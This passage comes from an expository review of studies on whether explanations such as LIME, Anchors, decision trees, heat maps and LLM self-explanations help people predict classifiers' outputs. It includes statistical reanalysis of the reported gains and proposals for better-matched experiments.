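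The theorem doesn't apply to linear classifiers, because they aren't flexible enough to reshape. In a linear classifier, a column's score is its weight times the value's distance from the column's average, so dividing the score by that distance gives the weight, which determines the effect of any change. The theorem also doesn't cover gradients when the change is very small, though they would be less help with a change of ten hours.

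The theorem also concerns the explanation of one input, whereas participants in a forward test see several. If the person who works 50 hours is among the explained examples, participants can tell the classifiers apart, because her score is +0.2 under classifier A and −0.3 under classifier B. With only one column, scores for all five people and one output would be enough to recover the whole table. When columns interact, participants can learn much less from a few examples.

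Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question first and then, where possible, answering it by running the model repeatedly. An engineer who wants to know what the model outputs at 50 hours instead of 40 can change the input and run it again. A participant in a simulation test can't do this, but the researchers could give her the classifier's outputs on some nearby inputs as the explanation, as long as they leave out the inputs she will be tested on.

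The theorem accounts for only some of the small gains. It covers none of the methods that Hase and Bansal tested, because LIME isn't complete (its total for "This movie is not bad" was 0.80 when the classifier's output was 0.90), and Anchors, prototypes and decision boundary paths don't produce scores that add up in this way. It covers integrated gradients, which didn't help participants simulate BERT in Arora and colleagues' study. The coefficients of the linear classifier didn't help there either, but the theorem doesn't apply to them.

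### Weights and rules for the same classifier

Even when an explanation contains the answer, its format affects whether people can find it. Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, tested this with global explanations of two neural networks. One network classified wines as low or high quality from their chemical composition, and the other classified mushrooms as edible or poisonous from their physical features. Each used six columns of data. The networks were right on 85.0% of wines and 78.2% of mushrooms.

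Rawshan and colleagues imitated each network with a linear model and with a decision tree, a chart in which each branch compares one column with a threshold. Participants given weights saw three or six factors to multiply by the values in the record. Those given rules saw a tree two or three levels deep. A hybrid group saw one or the other at random on each trial. Rawshan and colleagues chose the test records so that both imitations agreed with the network on 90% of them, so a difference between the formats on these records can't be due to one being more faithful than the other.

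The 340 participants, recruited online, each did 40 forward trials, in which they predicted the network's output for a record and then saw the actual output. They could see the explanation in some trials and had to rely on their memory of it in others. They then did 40 counterfactual trials, in which they had to flip the network's output by changing one value in a record as little as possible. This counterfactual task is close to Doshi-Velez and Kim's original version.

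With rules on the screen, participants predicted 78.7% of the outputs for mushrooms and 74.8% for wine. When they had to remember the rules, accuracy fell to 63.9% for both. Participants with weights did about equally well with and without the explanation in view, as did the hybrid group. The clear differences between the two formats were these:

| Task | Weights | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Forward, mushrooms, explanation visible | 65.6% | 78.7% |
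| Forward, wine, explanation hidden | 72.3% | 63.9% |
| Counterfactual, wine | 43.6% | 26.8% |

Rules were better for mushrooms. Rawshan and colleagues suggest this is because the relationships in the mushroom data are less linear and the mushroom tree was slightly smaller than the wine tree. They found no significant difference between the formats on the counterfactual task with mushrooms.

None of these differences measures a gain over having no explanation, because every participant saw explanations at some point. People in the weights group scored 72.3% on wine without looking at the weights, perhaps because they remembered them or because they had learned from seeing the network's output after every trial. A group that never saw an explanation would have distinguished these two causes. The sample also excluded 300 people who failed a check that they understood the interface and the explanations.

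### How people used the two formats

Before the main study, Rawshan and colleagues asked 24 undergraduates to think aloud while they did the same tasks. The labels were "Type 1" and "Type 2", so that knowledge of wine or mushrooms wouldn't help. From the transcripts, they identified seven strategies:

| Strategy | Format | Task | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate calculation | Weights | Forward | Multiplies the larger factors by the values and roughly adds the results |
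| Feature attribution | Weights | Forward | Ignores the numbers and judges from the direction of each factor and whether the value looks high or low |
| Following the tree | Rules | Forward | Compares a value with a threshold, takes the branch and repeats |
| Inverse calculation | Weights | Counterfactual | Works out how far the total is from zero and divides by a factor |
| Inverse feature attribution | Weights | Counterfactual | Moves an influential value until the total feels as if it has crossed zero |
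| Threshold crossing | Rules | Counterfactual | Moves a value past the threshold at the top or bottom of the tree |
| Reusing an earlier change | Either | Counterfactual | Repeats an edit from a previous trial |

These strategies suggest why rules were harder to recall than to read. A person with the tree in view only has to check two or three thresholds. Without it, she must remember the order of the columns on each branch and their thresholds. Because different records take different branches, she may have to remember up to seven thresholds for a tree with three levels. A single mistake can send her to the wrong part of the tree. One student compared a value with 0.56 when the threshold was 0.72. If someone remembers each step correctly 85% of the time, she gets through three steps without a mistake only 61% of the time.

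Misremembering weights does less harm. A person who remembers only that alcohol counts strongly towards Type 2 and acidity counts against it will get the clear cases right, and a somewhat wrong weight often leaves the sign of the total unchanged. One student in the interviews forgot all the factors but one. Another was confident that the explanation made no difference because he could remember all of it.

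One result doesn't fit the memory account very well. Rawshan and colleagues found no significant effect of complexity, although a tree with two levels should be much easier to memorise than one with three. They aimed for at least 20 participants per condition, which may be too few to detect the difference.

Rawshan and colleagues built a computer model of a participant to find out which strategies worked best. The model simulates fading memory and noisy decisions, and it chooses the strategy with the best balance of accuracy and time. After they fitted it to each person's answers, its accuracy across the forward conditions was typically within 1.8 points of people's, with a correlation of 0.91.

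In these simulations, the feature attribution strategy was right on 73.3% of wine trials and approximate calculation on 48.1%. The wine data contain larger numbers, which make mental arithmetic harder. On mushroom trials, approximate calculation did better, at 62.7% against 52.8%. If the simulations are right, researchers could raise accuracy on wine by teaching participants to ignore the exact factors, without changing the explanation. But nobody observed which strategies the 340 participants used, and a different model with other strategies might fit their answers equally well.

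The counterfactual results illustrate another way an explanation can miss the question. Rawshan and colleagues say counterfactual tasks are inherently harder than forward ones, but the percentages don't establish this, since guessing gets 50% in the forward task and there is no equivalent figure for changing a value at random. The very poor results on wine among people given rules seem more informative. The rules' thresholds come from the decision tree, and the network's output doesn't have to change at the same values. Suppose the tree switches from low to high quality when alcohol passes 11%. A participant told to change as little as possible moves a wine from 10.8% to 11.1%. The tree's output flips, but the network's input has barely changed, so its output may well stay the same.

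A decision tree that imitates a network and agrees with it on 90% of ordinary records can be much less accurate on records that people have edited to lie just past the tree's thresholds. Two findings support this. People with rules made smaller changes than people with weights, probably because they remembered specific thresholds, and in the simulations, accuracy rose when the simulated participant moved values further past the boundary. Rawshan and colleagues infer that the boundaries of their explanations differ substantially from the network's. They could measure the disagreement directly by running both the tree and the network on every edit that participants made and reporting how often the two agreed.

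### Explanations in a model's own words

Large language models can explain their answers in sentences, which could in principle address any question. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (January 2026) tested whether such explanations help people predict GPT-4's answers to yes/no questions that require some background knowledge. Its 28 volunteers saw a question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted GPT-4's answer to a changed version of the question, first without its explanation and then with it. Simulation accuracy rose 2 points, from 61.4% to 63.4%. With 700 predictions in each phase, a rough 95% interval for the gain is ±5 points. Participants' confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

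The gain was largest, at 6 points, when the new question was the old one with supporting facts added. For new questions that a language model had written freely, it was between −2 and +1 points. Much as with the two film reviews, the volunteers' written reasons show that an explanation helped when it contained a criterion that also applied to the new question, but not when the new question changed a condition that the explanation didn't mention. One participant had read that a dealer could buy a Boeing 737-800 "if all conditions align", and couldn't tell what the model would answer once a condition had changed. Other explanations misled people with a plausible detail that was irrelevant to the new answer.

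Explanations raised scores far more for LLM simulators than for human volunteers, but much of the difference comes from how the study scored unanswered questions. The LLMs could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, while the volunteers had to answer every question. In one typical condition, explanations raised the weaker LLM's overall accuracy from 47.6% to 80.7%. The share of questions it attempted rose from 56.6% to 91.4%, while its accuracy on those questions rose only from 84.3% to 88.2%. If coin flips replaced the missing answers, the gain in overall accuracy would be about 16 points instead of 33.

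### Checking the match

Before blaming participants for a small gain, researchers can write down what a participant would need to know to answer each test item and check whether the explanation contains it. The evidence above suggests some pairings:

| What participants must predict | What they need | A format that could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| The output after an edit that leaves the important words alone | A sufficient condition | Anchor |
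| The output after an edit that replaces an important word | The effect of similar replacements | Several edited versions with their outputs |
| The output on a new input, with the explanation in view | A rule that covers most inputs | Small decision tree |
| The output on a new input, from memory | The direction and rough size of a few effects | Short list of global weights |

The last two rows are based mainly on one study that used six-column data, so they are starting points for a comparison and may not hold for other classifiers.

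For the comparison, researchers should first label each test item by whether the explanation implies an answer. A short program can check whether the edited review still contains the words in an anchor's rule, or, for LIME, whether every replaced word has a known weight. Researchers can then randomly assign participants to see the original explanation, a format that fits the task, or examples without explanations, keeping the items the same and the amount of reading about equal across groups. They need at least 360 predictions per group to detect a 10-point difference between two groups, and at least twice as many to compare the groups separately on items where the explanation implies an answer and items where it doesn't.

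If the better-matched format clearly raises accuracy above both other groups, the original explanation did not answer the question participants were asked. If accuracy improves only on items the explanation covers, that suggests coverage is too low, which more or better-chosen examples might fix. If participants do no better even on items where the answer follows directly from the explanation, changing the format again is unlikely to help, and the researchers should find out what participants based their predictions on.

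## Text, tables and images

The type of data could plausibly affect how much explanations help, but the evidence that it does is weak. The largest gain in Hase and Bansal's study came from LIME on income records, while LIME added almost nothing on film reviews. In studies of images, however, gains have differed more between two sets of photographs than they did between those records and reviews.

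### Reasons to expect a difference

The income data are a table with about a dozen columns, and every record has a value in each. LIME listed five weighted features per example, so the 16 explained records contained 80 weights, or six or seven per column on average. A student who noticed that education usually had a positive weight could use this on every new record. The explained reviews had about as many weights, but most words appear in few reviews. A word that occurs in one review in a hundred has a 15% chance of occurring in at least one of the 16 examples, and it helps only if it occurs again in the test.

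Words also change their effect with context, as "bad" does after "not". Similarly, a table column may raise the probability for one person and lower it for another. A column's weight in one record applies to other records only if the classifier treats the column in much the same way across them.

A heat map that highlights a fox's ears in a photograph shows where the classifier found its evidence, but not whether it responded to their shape, colour or size.

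People also have strong expectations about some kinds of data. Almost anyone can judge whether a review is favourable or a photograph shows a cat. Baer and colleagues chose line graphs for their experiment partly because people can often recognise the object in a photograph even when the explanation is poor.

Two earlier results count against simple versions of these ideas. Hase and Bansal concluded that LIME helped on income records in the counterfactual test too, where no weight has to carry over from other rows. Arora and colleagues' linear classifier of hotel reviews gave each word the same weight in every context, but participants who saw the weights didn't predict its outputs significantly better. Changes in word meaning across contexts can't explain that result, although the rarity of words might.

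### Ten points between reviews and records

LIME's gain was +0.99 ± 9.58 points on reviews and +11.25 ± 8.83 on records. One of these is statistically significant and the other is not, which makes it tempting to say that LIME works on tables and fails on text. That claim is about the difference between the two gains, 10.3 points, and the difference has its own interval. For independent estimates the widths combine as squares:

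√(9.58² + 8.83²) = 13.0

The interval therefore runs from −2.8 to +23.3 points, with a p-value of about .12. Independence is a reasonable assumption because the ten students who came back for a second test got a new dataset and a new method, so nobody used LIME on both datasets. However, all the students within a dataset saw the same items, so the difference may also reflect which reviews and records Hase and Bansal chose.

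LIME also shows the largest difference of the five methods, so picking it out after seeing the results exaggerates the effect. The same arithmetic for every method gives:

| Method | Gain on records minus gain on reviews |
|---|---|
| LIME | +10.3 ± 13.0 |
| Decision boundary | +7.2 ± 16.6 |
| Anchors | +3.3 ± 12.7 |
| Prototypes | −2.0 ± 14.0 |
| Composite | −3.5 ± 15.1 |
| Average | +3.1 ± 6.4 |

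Two of the five methods did better on reviews. The data are compatible with either a large advantage for tables or none. The study would have needed about three and a half times as much data on both reviews and records to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 10-point difference for LIME.

### Wolves, leaves and foxes

The largest simulation study of image explanations comes from Colin and colleagues, who treat the participant as a predictor of the classifier. Participants could see heat maps only on the examples they studied, never on the new images. Colin and colleagues call their measure of the benefit Utility:

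Utility-K = simulation accuracy after K examples with explanations ÷ simulation accuracy after K examples without

The overall Utility score is the area under the curve that connects this ratio at 5, 10 and 15 examples. A score of 1 means that the explanations added nothing. Because Utility is a ratio, the same gain produces a higher score when accuracy without explanations is lower. On two of the image tasks below, gains of 9.5 and 9.6 points correspond to scores of 1.15 and 1.13.

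Colin and colleagues recruited 1,150 people online, of whom 723 passed a practice task, a quiz on the instructions and attention checks. Each person worked on one task in one of eight groups of about 30. Six groups saw heat maps from different methods and one saw none. The eighth saw maps that mark whatever stands out to the eye, regardless of the classifier, to control for the possibility that any heat map makes people look harder. Each of the three rounds had five examples followed by seven new images. The examples stayed available during the test, so participants had less to remember than Hase and Bansal's students did.

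The three tasks were:

- **Husky or wolf.** The classifier had learned from biased photographs and relied on the background, such as snow or grass, instead of the animal. It was right on half of the images that participants saw.
- **Leaves.** The classifier distinguished two plant families that people can't tell apart by the shape of the leaf. Colin and colleagues didn't control for prior knowledge, because they expected few participants to know botany.
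- **Foxes.** A standard network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, distinguished red foxes from kit foxes, a pair it often confuses. Again it was right on half of the images.

The table gives the gain in percentage points, averaged over the three rounds. Bold marks the gains that were significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

| Heat map during training | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
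|---|---|---|---|
| None (simulation accuracy) | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Saliency | +4.0 | **+9.6** | +0.1 |
| Gradient × pixel value | +4.1 | +4.5 | −3.2 |
| Integrated gradients | +9.5 | **+8.3** | −1.3 |
| SmoothGrad (gradient averaged over noisy copies) | **+12.4** | **+9.8** | −4.4 |
| Occlusion (covers one patch at a time) | **+13.3** | +7.4 | −4.5 |
| Grad-CAM | **+20.9** | +7.4 | −6.3 |
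| Map unrelated to the classifier | −3.0 | +1.6 | −3.8 |

Grad-CAM raised accuracy by 21 points on one set of photographs and lowered it by 6 on another. This 27-point difference, within one type of data and one experimental design, is much larger than the 10-point difference between LIME's effects on text and tables.

The best method also depended on the task. Colin and colleagues suggest that Grad-CAM's coarse maps suit a classifier that uses the whole background, while plain saliency maps, which mark fine detail, suit one that uses the veins or edge of a leaf. A researcher who had tested only saliency maps on huskies would have found a small gain and might have attributed it to photographs in general.

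On leaves, participants without heat maps already predicted the classifier's output correctly 70% of the time after five examples. If the classifier is usually correct on these leaves, someone who learns to tell the two families apart will also predict its outputs. Some of the gain from heat maps may then come from participants learning about leaves, because the maps highlight the veins.

The fox result is stronger evidence against a large gain than against a small one. Each group made about 630 predictions, so even if all of them were independent, the study had at least an 80% chance of detecting a gain only if the gain was about 8 points or more.

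### Where the classifier looked and what it saw

Colin and colleagues tested three possible reasons for the failure on foxes. One was that the heat maps were less faithful there, but their Deletion scores showed no pattern that would explain the failure. On the other two tasks, some of the methods with the best scores were the least useful to people. Insertion and a third faithfulness score predicted usefulness no better. With only six methods per task, these comparisons are poor evidence that faithfulness does harm, but they also don't support the idea that more faithful maps would have prevented the failure on foxes.

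The maps might also have been too complicated to read. Colin and colleagues measured each map's complexity by how well it compressed as a JPEG. Simpler maps were associated with larger gains on huskies, but the result on leaves was inconclusive. The fox maps were no more complex than the others.

Colin and colleagues favour the explanation that heat maps show where to look but not what to look for. On the husky task, the location is enough, because a participant who sees the snow highlighted can work out the rule. Red foxes and kit foxes have similar ears and snouts, so highlighting an ear helps little. To test this explanation, the researchers cut out the most highlighted patches for each class and measured how alike the patches looked, using a neural network trained to approximate human judgement. Gains were smaller when the patches were more alike, and all six methods had high similarity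 scores on foxes, between 0.378 and 0.410.

The paper suggests that heat maps may stop helping above some level of similarity, but its results don't fit a strict threshold. Integrated gradients had a similarity score of 0.411 on leaves, higher than any method had on foxes, and still produced a significant gain of 8 points. Similarity may still be one of several things that limit the gain.

An older experiment supports the idea that heat maps convey little about what a classifier responds to. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) showed 50 online workers heat maps and asked which of two concepts mattered more to a classifier. The workers were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right.

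If missing information about "what" caused the failure on foxes, supplying it should help. *CRAFT* (2022) describes a method for doing this. It finds groups of image patches that a network represents similarly, estimates how much each group matters to a class, and shows people example patches with heat maps of where they occur. On Colin and colleagues' three tasks, the gains were 33 points on huskies, 11 on leaves and −8 on foxes. With the patches alone, they were 23, 9 and −7. The figures for participants who saw no concept explanations are identical to those in the earlier study, so the researchers probably recruited the concept participants later, which makes the comparison less reliable than a randomised one.

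Showing people what the classifier saw, as well as where it looked, clearly helped when the classifier relied on the background, but it did not help with foxes. The patches may have failed to show the difference between two similar animals. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024), a doctoral thesis that covers this work, suggests that heat maps may leave out too much, or that the network's reasoning may be too unlike a person's, in which case researchers should change how they train the network.

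Another, simpler possibility is that the fox network's mistakes follow no rule that 15 examples could reveal. Both the husky and the fox tests included equal numbers of correct and incorrect outputs, but the husky classifier's mistakes followed one rule, so it labeled a husky on snow as a wolf. The fox network learned from ordinary photographs with no such planted cue.

### Cats and horses

In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) found that heat maps gave a small gain on ordinary photographs. Their network could report several objects in one image, and 64 people with technical backgrounds predicted whether it would report a cat, or a horse, in each of 14 new images. For each new image, participants saw 12 similar-looking examples with the network's outputs: six correct detections, three animals it had missed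 and three false alarms. Half of the participants saw heat maps on the examples, but nobody saw them on the new images. Half of those with heat maps, and half of those without, also saw the network's scores for the ten most likely objects. Participants earned 50 pence for each correct answer.

Heat maps raised simulation accuracy from 55.1% to 60.7%, a gain of 5.6 points (p = .045). The 95% interval, estimated from the published spread of scores, is about ±5.5 points, so the true gain could be anywhere from about zero to 11 points. The observed gain amounts to less than one extra correct answer in 14 for the average participant. Showing the network's scores made no significant difference.

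These accuracy figures look worse given the mix of images Alqaraawi and colleagues used. The 14 images comprised six correct detections, four misses and four false alarms, with none on which the network correctly reported no animal. Someone who always answered that the network would report the animal would have scored 10 out of 14, or 71%, more than either group. Participants didn't know the mix, so their lower scores don't prove that they learned nothing, but 50% is the wrong baseline for this test.

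The gain seems to come almost entirely from the network's mistakes. The paper gives two different sets of accuracy figures for them, and the higher set, in its conclusion, probably belongs to the participants who saw heat maps. On that reading, subtraction gives the figures for the rest:

| What the network did | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Detected the animal (6 images) | 79% | 80% |
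| Missed the animal (4 images) | 30% | 44% |
| Reported an animal that wasn't there (4 images) | 45% | 49% |

If this is right, the maps mainly helped people anticipate misses. But the improvement is only 18 more correct answers out of 128, on four photographs. Alqaraawi and colleagues also warn that their design doesn't support conclusions about each kind of output. Even with heat maps, participants did worse than chance on the network's mistakes. They expected the network to be right in 67% of cases, but it was right in 43%.

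Participants also listed the features they thought the network used, and their lists show that heat maps changed what they paid attention to. With maps, 84% of the features they named were things a map could highlight, such as legs, tails or outlines, compared with 55% without maps, when people more often named the background or the colour. But noticing a horse's legs doesn't show how much the score would fall if they were hidden, and in the next photograph the legs will be at a different angle and size. Contrast and lighting may matter as much, but a heat map can't mark them because they belong to the whole image. When the network missed an animal, the map highlighted very little, so it couldn't show what the network had failed to find.

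### What else varies between the tasks

Besides their type, Hase and Bansal's reviews and records differed in how accurately students could predict the classifier's output before seeing explanations, at 63% on reviews and 71% on records. A higher starting point leaves less room for a gain, so it can't explain why LIME did better on records. It may mean that the income classifier was easier to learn, with or without explanations.

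The number of features matters too. Alqaraawi and colleagues describe experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which 1,250 people estimated the output of a linear model presented as a table. People did better when the model used two features and showed its weights than when it used eight. Results can also differ between tables with the same number of columns. Rules beat weights on the mushroom dataset but not on the wine dataset, though both had six columns.

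In the examples where explanations helped most, a single simple rule also covered nearly every input. The husky classifier depended on the background. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, the rule was whether the highlighted part of a line was a peak or a valley. The group shown fully correct heat maps had an average accuracy reliably above guessing by the seventh training example, even though line graphs have no named columns and the feature appeared in a different place each time. By contrast, the fox network and the film-review classifier probably combine many cues. This pattern is only an after-the-fact interpretation of a few tasks. A researcher could test it by fitting a small decision tree to each classifier's outputs, using features that people can name, and checking whether gains are larger where the tree fits better.

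Recent studies don't settle whether text or images are harder. In 2025, Kares and colleagues compared three heat-map methods on photographs, but only with one another, so their study doesn't show how much any of them helped. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* reports simulation accuracy of 98% on beer reviews and 87% on news items, but participants could read the outputs off the explanations. In *XForecast* (2024), people drew forecasts of time series before and after reading a written explanation. Explanations that two automatic scores had rated useful improved their forecasts by 5%, and those rated not useful made them 11% worse. Forecasting isn't classification, and both figures are hard to generalise because the explanations were selected by score. Still, explanations helped in one case and hurt in the other even though the type of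 data was the same.

Müller's review of heat-map studies found that other kinds of explanation usually outperformed heat maps, which again suggests that results on images depend partly on the type of explanation people see.

### Matching the tasks

To find out whether the type of data limits a gain, researchers need to run the same explanation method and the same test on two tasks that are alike in other respects. For LIME on text and tables, this could work as follows:

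1. Choose a text classifier and a table classifier that are right equally often, and balance the test items by model correctness.
2. Run a pilot without explanations, and adjust the test items until people predict both classifiers about equally well.
3. Show the same number of weighted features per example in both tasks.
4. Count how many test items contain a feature that LIME weighted in the study examples, since this is the main proposed advantage of tables.
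5. Randomly assign participants to reviews or records, with or without explanations, and compare the two gains.

If simulation accuracy is near 65%, a study needs at least 710 predictions in each of the four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between the gains. Detecting a single gain of that size takes half as many predictions per group.

If the difference disappears on matched tasks, task difficulty or the number of features caused it. If it remains, researchers can add reviews chosen to contain words from the study examples. A gain on those reviews alone would show that the rarity of words was the obstacle, and a better choice of examples might remove it. If explanations still don't help, the remaining possible causes are context and people's own reading of the reviews.

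A simpler experiment would keep one classifier and change only the display. Half the participants would see income records as tables, and the other half would see them as sentences, such as "Anna is 39, has a degree and works 40 hours a week." The outputs, weights and test items would be identical, so any difference in gain must come from how people read the two formats. If the gains are equal, turning a table into prose does not lower them by itself, and a researcher with a small gain on reviews should look at the reviews' vocabulary and the classifier.

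## Users who learn from example outputs or answer the task themselves

A participant can predict a classifier's outputs in two ways without an explanation. She can study example outputs and look for patterns. For instance, after seeing a dozen outputs from the toy classifier, she may notice that it labels almost every review negative, and always answering "negative" will then be right most of the time. She can also ignore the classifier and judge each input herself, but this fails on a review like "This movie is not dull". In both cases, an explanation can help only where her own method fails, and only if she is willing to give that method up.

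### Learning a model's habits from its answers

Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018), in *Do explanations make VQA models more predictable to a human?*, measured how much people learn from outputs alone. Their visual question answering (VQA) model was a classifier that chose one of 1,000 possible answers to a question about a photograph.

The model's answers followed patterns that people could in principle learn. When asked about the colour of a small object, such as a can of soda, it might give the dominant colour of the whole picture, even if the picture contained no can. In many cases its answer depended only on the first few words of the question, and it was very likely to answer "white" to a question that began "what color".

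Chandrasekaran and colleagues gave each of 280 online workers 100 photographs and one of seven questions, such as "Is it raining?" or "What color is the umbrella?" Some workers predicted the model's exact answer for each photograph (forward simulation), while others predicted only whether the model would answer correctly. For the exact-answer task, the researchers paired questions with random photographs, and earlier work suggests that the question doesn't apply to the photograph in about 79% of such pairs. Workers might have to predict which colour the model would give for an umbrella in a picture without one, so their own answers to the question were often no help.

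The first 50 photographs were for training and the other 50 for testing. After each training prediction, workers with feedback learned what the model had answered or, in the other task, whether the model had been right. Nobody received feedback during the test. All workers earned a bonus proportional to their score.

| Strategy or group | Exact answer | Right or wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Always the model's most common answer ("no") | 13.4% | |
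| Always its most common answer to that question | 31.43% | |
| Always "it will be right" | | 58.29% |
| Workers without feedback | 21.27% | 62.66% |
| Workers with feedback | 51.11% | 75.75% |

Feedback raised workers' accuracy by 29.84 points when they predicted the model's exact answer and by 13.09 points when they predicted whether the model would be right. Some of the first gain came from learning what form the answers take. Asked "What time is it?", the model gave answers such as "daytime" rather than clock times, so a worker who kept predicting "three o'clock" could never match it. But a worker who had learned only the most common answer to her question would have scored about 31%. Workers with feedback scored 20 points higher, so they had also learned which photographs go with which answers.

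Each worker saw 50 examples of the same question, which made this kind of learning easier. If the examples had been spread across all seven questions, each worker would have seen about seven per question, and feedback would probably have had a smaller effect.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues then added explanations of three kinds:

- a bar chart of the model's confidence in its five most likely answers, without the answers themselves,
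- maps of how much weight the model's attention mechanism gave to each region of the photograph and each word of the question,
- Grad-CAM heat maps for the model's most confident answer.

Some workers saw explanations throughout, together with feedback. Others had feedback but saw explanations only during training, and a third group had no feedback and saw explanations only during the test. None of these arrangements changed accuracy significantly on either task. The first and third favored the explanations, since workers saw the explanation of the same photograph whose answer they had to predict, so forgetting can't explain those two results.

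The study could still have missed a modest gain. Its 280 workers were split across two tasks with up to eleven arrangements each, which leaves about 13 workers and 650 test predictions per group. Even if all those predictions were independent, the gain would have had to be about 8 points or more for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The explanations clearly added much less than 50 rounds of feedback on exact answers, but they may have added as much as most methods seemed to add in Hase and Bansal's study.

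### Redundant explanations and ignored ones

This result could mean that the outputs had already taught workers everything the explanations could, or that workers ignored the explanations. These possibilities are easy to confuse but need different remedies. A redundant explanation may be good in itself and would help someone who had seen fewer outputs, whereas an ignored one would need a better display or better instructions.

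The explanations didn't help workers who received no feedback, as they should have if they were merely redundant with it. But this is weaker evidence against redundancy than it seems, because those workers never saw the model's answers and so couldn't learn what a highlighted region meant for the answer. A bright patch on an umbrella, for example, doesn't show which colour the model will choose. People may need to see outputs before they can interpret a heat map, and those outputs may then teach them so much that the heat map adds little.

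A further possibility is that the explanations contained little to learn. Chandrasekaran and colleagues also trained programs to predict the model's successes and failures, which gives some idea of what was there:

| What the program received | Right or wrong |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the top answer | 60% |
| Confidence in the top five answers | 61.43% |
| Features of the question and the photograph | 65% |
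| Features of the question and the Grad-CAM map | 73.14% |
| Confidence in all 1,000 answers | 81% |

Always predicting success would score 58.29%, so the five bars that workers saw would have been almost useless for this task even to someone who used them perfectly. Grad-CAM maps contained useful information, but a program trained on two-thirds of the dataset's validation questions did slightly worse with them than people did after 50 rounds of feedback. Chandrasekaran and colleagues caution against using these figures to compare people with programs, and the programs weren't designed to get the most out of each explanation.

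Some evidence suggests that people don't ignore explanations. In Arora and colleagues' editing study, participants mostly edited the words that the explanations highlighted. That doesn't show that they could use the highlights to make predictions, and in Baer and colleagues' experiment many people stayed near chance even with exact heat maps. People can also read too much into an explanation, so using it may not make them more accurate. When Chandrasekaran and colleagues tried the tasks themselves, they found it easy to "overfit" to the explanations and to see patterns that weren't there.

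How large the gain looks depends on the comparison group. A researcher who compared workers who had feedback and Grad-CAM maps with workers who had neither would have found a gain of about 30 points on exact answers. She might have credited the maps, although feedback produced nearly all of it. Hase and Bansal avoided this by keeping the examples and outputs the same in both rounds. They wrote that no earlier evaluation had included such a baseline, but the feedback-only group in the 2018 study comes very close to one. A gain over this baseline is the extra effect of explanations on people who have already learned from outputs, and it should be smaller than a gain over people who have seen nothing.

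### Simulated users

A program can show how much an explanation would help someone who used all of it. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, trained small neural networks, which they call agents, to predict a classifier's output on income records. Each agent received the record, and in most conditions an explanation as well. Chen and colleagues trained agents on between 16 and 1,000 records, tested them on 250 new ones, and set their accuracy beside figures for people from Hase and Bansal's study:

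| Explanation | Agent, 16 records | Agent, 1,000 records | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 88.7% | 70.7% |
| Anchors | 89.2% | 93.7% | 75.8% |
| LIME, all the numbers that students saw | 94.2% | 100% | 81.9% |
| LIME, weights only | 86.3% | 96.3% | |

LIME ranks first and Anchors second for both agents and people, which is the result Chen and colleagues wanted to check. The tasks behind the 81.9% and 94 to 100% figures differ too much for the gap between them to show how much of LIME's explanations people failed to use.

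The agents received the explanation of every record they were tested on, whereas Hase and Bansal's students never saw explanations of their forward-test records. LIME's explanations also included its predicted output, which an agent could copy to score well, so Chen and colleagues trained further agents on the weights alone. With 16 training records, these agents were right 86.3% of the time (standard error 5.5 points), only 4 points more often than agents without explanations. So with about as many examples as the students had, even a network given the test record's own weights may have gained very little from them.

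The figures for people also combine forward and counterfactual simulation. Each figure adds a method's gain to the students' accuracy before explanations, and both numbers are pooled across the two tests. In the counterfactual test, the explanation belonged to the unedited record. Students didn't have what the agents had in either test. The students' test items were also split evenly between right and wrong outputs, whereas Chen and colleagues appear to have drawn the agents' records at random, which may be why agents without explanations scored so much higher than people.

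Chen and colleagues' second comparison is much fairer, and it rules out both ways people can manage without an explanation. They showed online workers the height, length and price of invented pieces of furniture, and asked whether the model would give a longer piece a higher price. A different model set the price of each piece, so nobody could learn from example outputs how any one model set prices. The prices came from artificial formulas, so knowing about real furniture didn't help either. Each group had 20 workers, who each answered 15 practice questions, with feedback after every five, and then 15 test questions without feedback.

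Three groups also saw an importance score for each measurement. The scores came from LIME, SHAP, or a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each measurement.

| Importance scores | People | Agent, 16 training items |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.6% | 55.6% |
| LIME | 69.4% | 94.5% |
| SHAP | 41.4% | 52.5% |
| Generalised additive model | 45.7% | 53.5% |

LIME raised people's accuracy by 20.8 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 7 to 34 points. This is one of the largest gains from any explanation of tabular data, and it appeared where people had no other information to use. The other two kinds of score didn't help people or agents.

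The task was also unusually well suited to LIME. Workers could tell whether the price would rise directly from the sign of LIME's score for length. There were only two measurements, and in pilot studies workers had struggled with three or more. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the 20.8 points is due to workers having no other way to answer. It does show that online workers can use importance scores when they can read the answer directly from them.

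Here the agents and the people also had nearly the same task. Both saw each test item's own scores and had about the same number of practice items, so the 25-point gap between 69.4% and 94.5% is a reasonable estimate of how much useful information the workers didn't use. The workers varied widely, with a standard deviation of 28 points, and Chen and colleagues believe that many, but not all, learned to read the scores. Explaining the scores in more detail didn't solve this. In a pilot, workers who had read a fuller definition applied it as a strategy instead of learning from the feedback.

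### Language models that answer the task themselves

The furniture workers had no opinion of their own to fall back on, but people and language models can do most classifiers' tasks themselves. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when the simulator can solve the task itself. Four LLMs, none with more than about 15 billion parameters, predicted the outputs of six text classifiers that sorted film reviews by sentiment, news items by topic, biographies by occupation and short texts by emotion. In the fullest version, the prompt showed the simulator 20 texts with the classifier's outputs and explanations, and the simulator predicted the outputs on 20 new texts. The researchers balanced the texts by whether the classifier had labeled them correctly.

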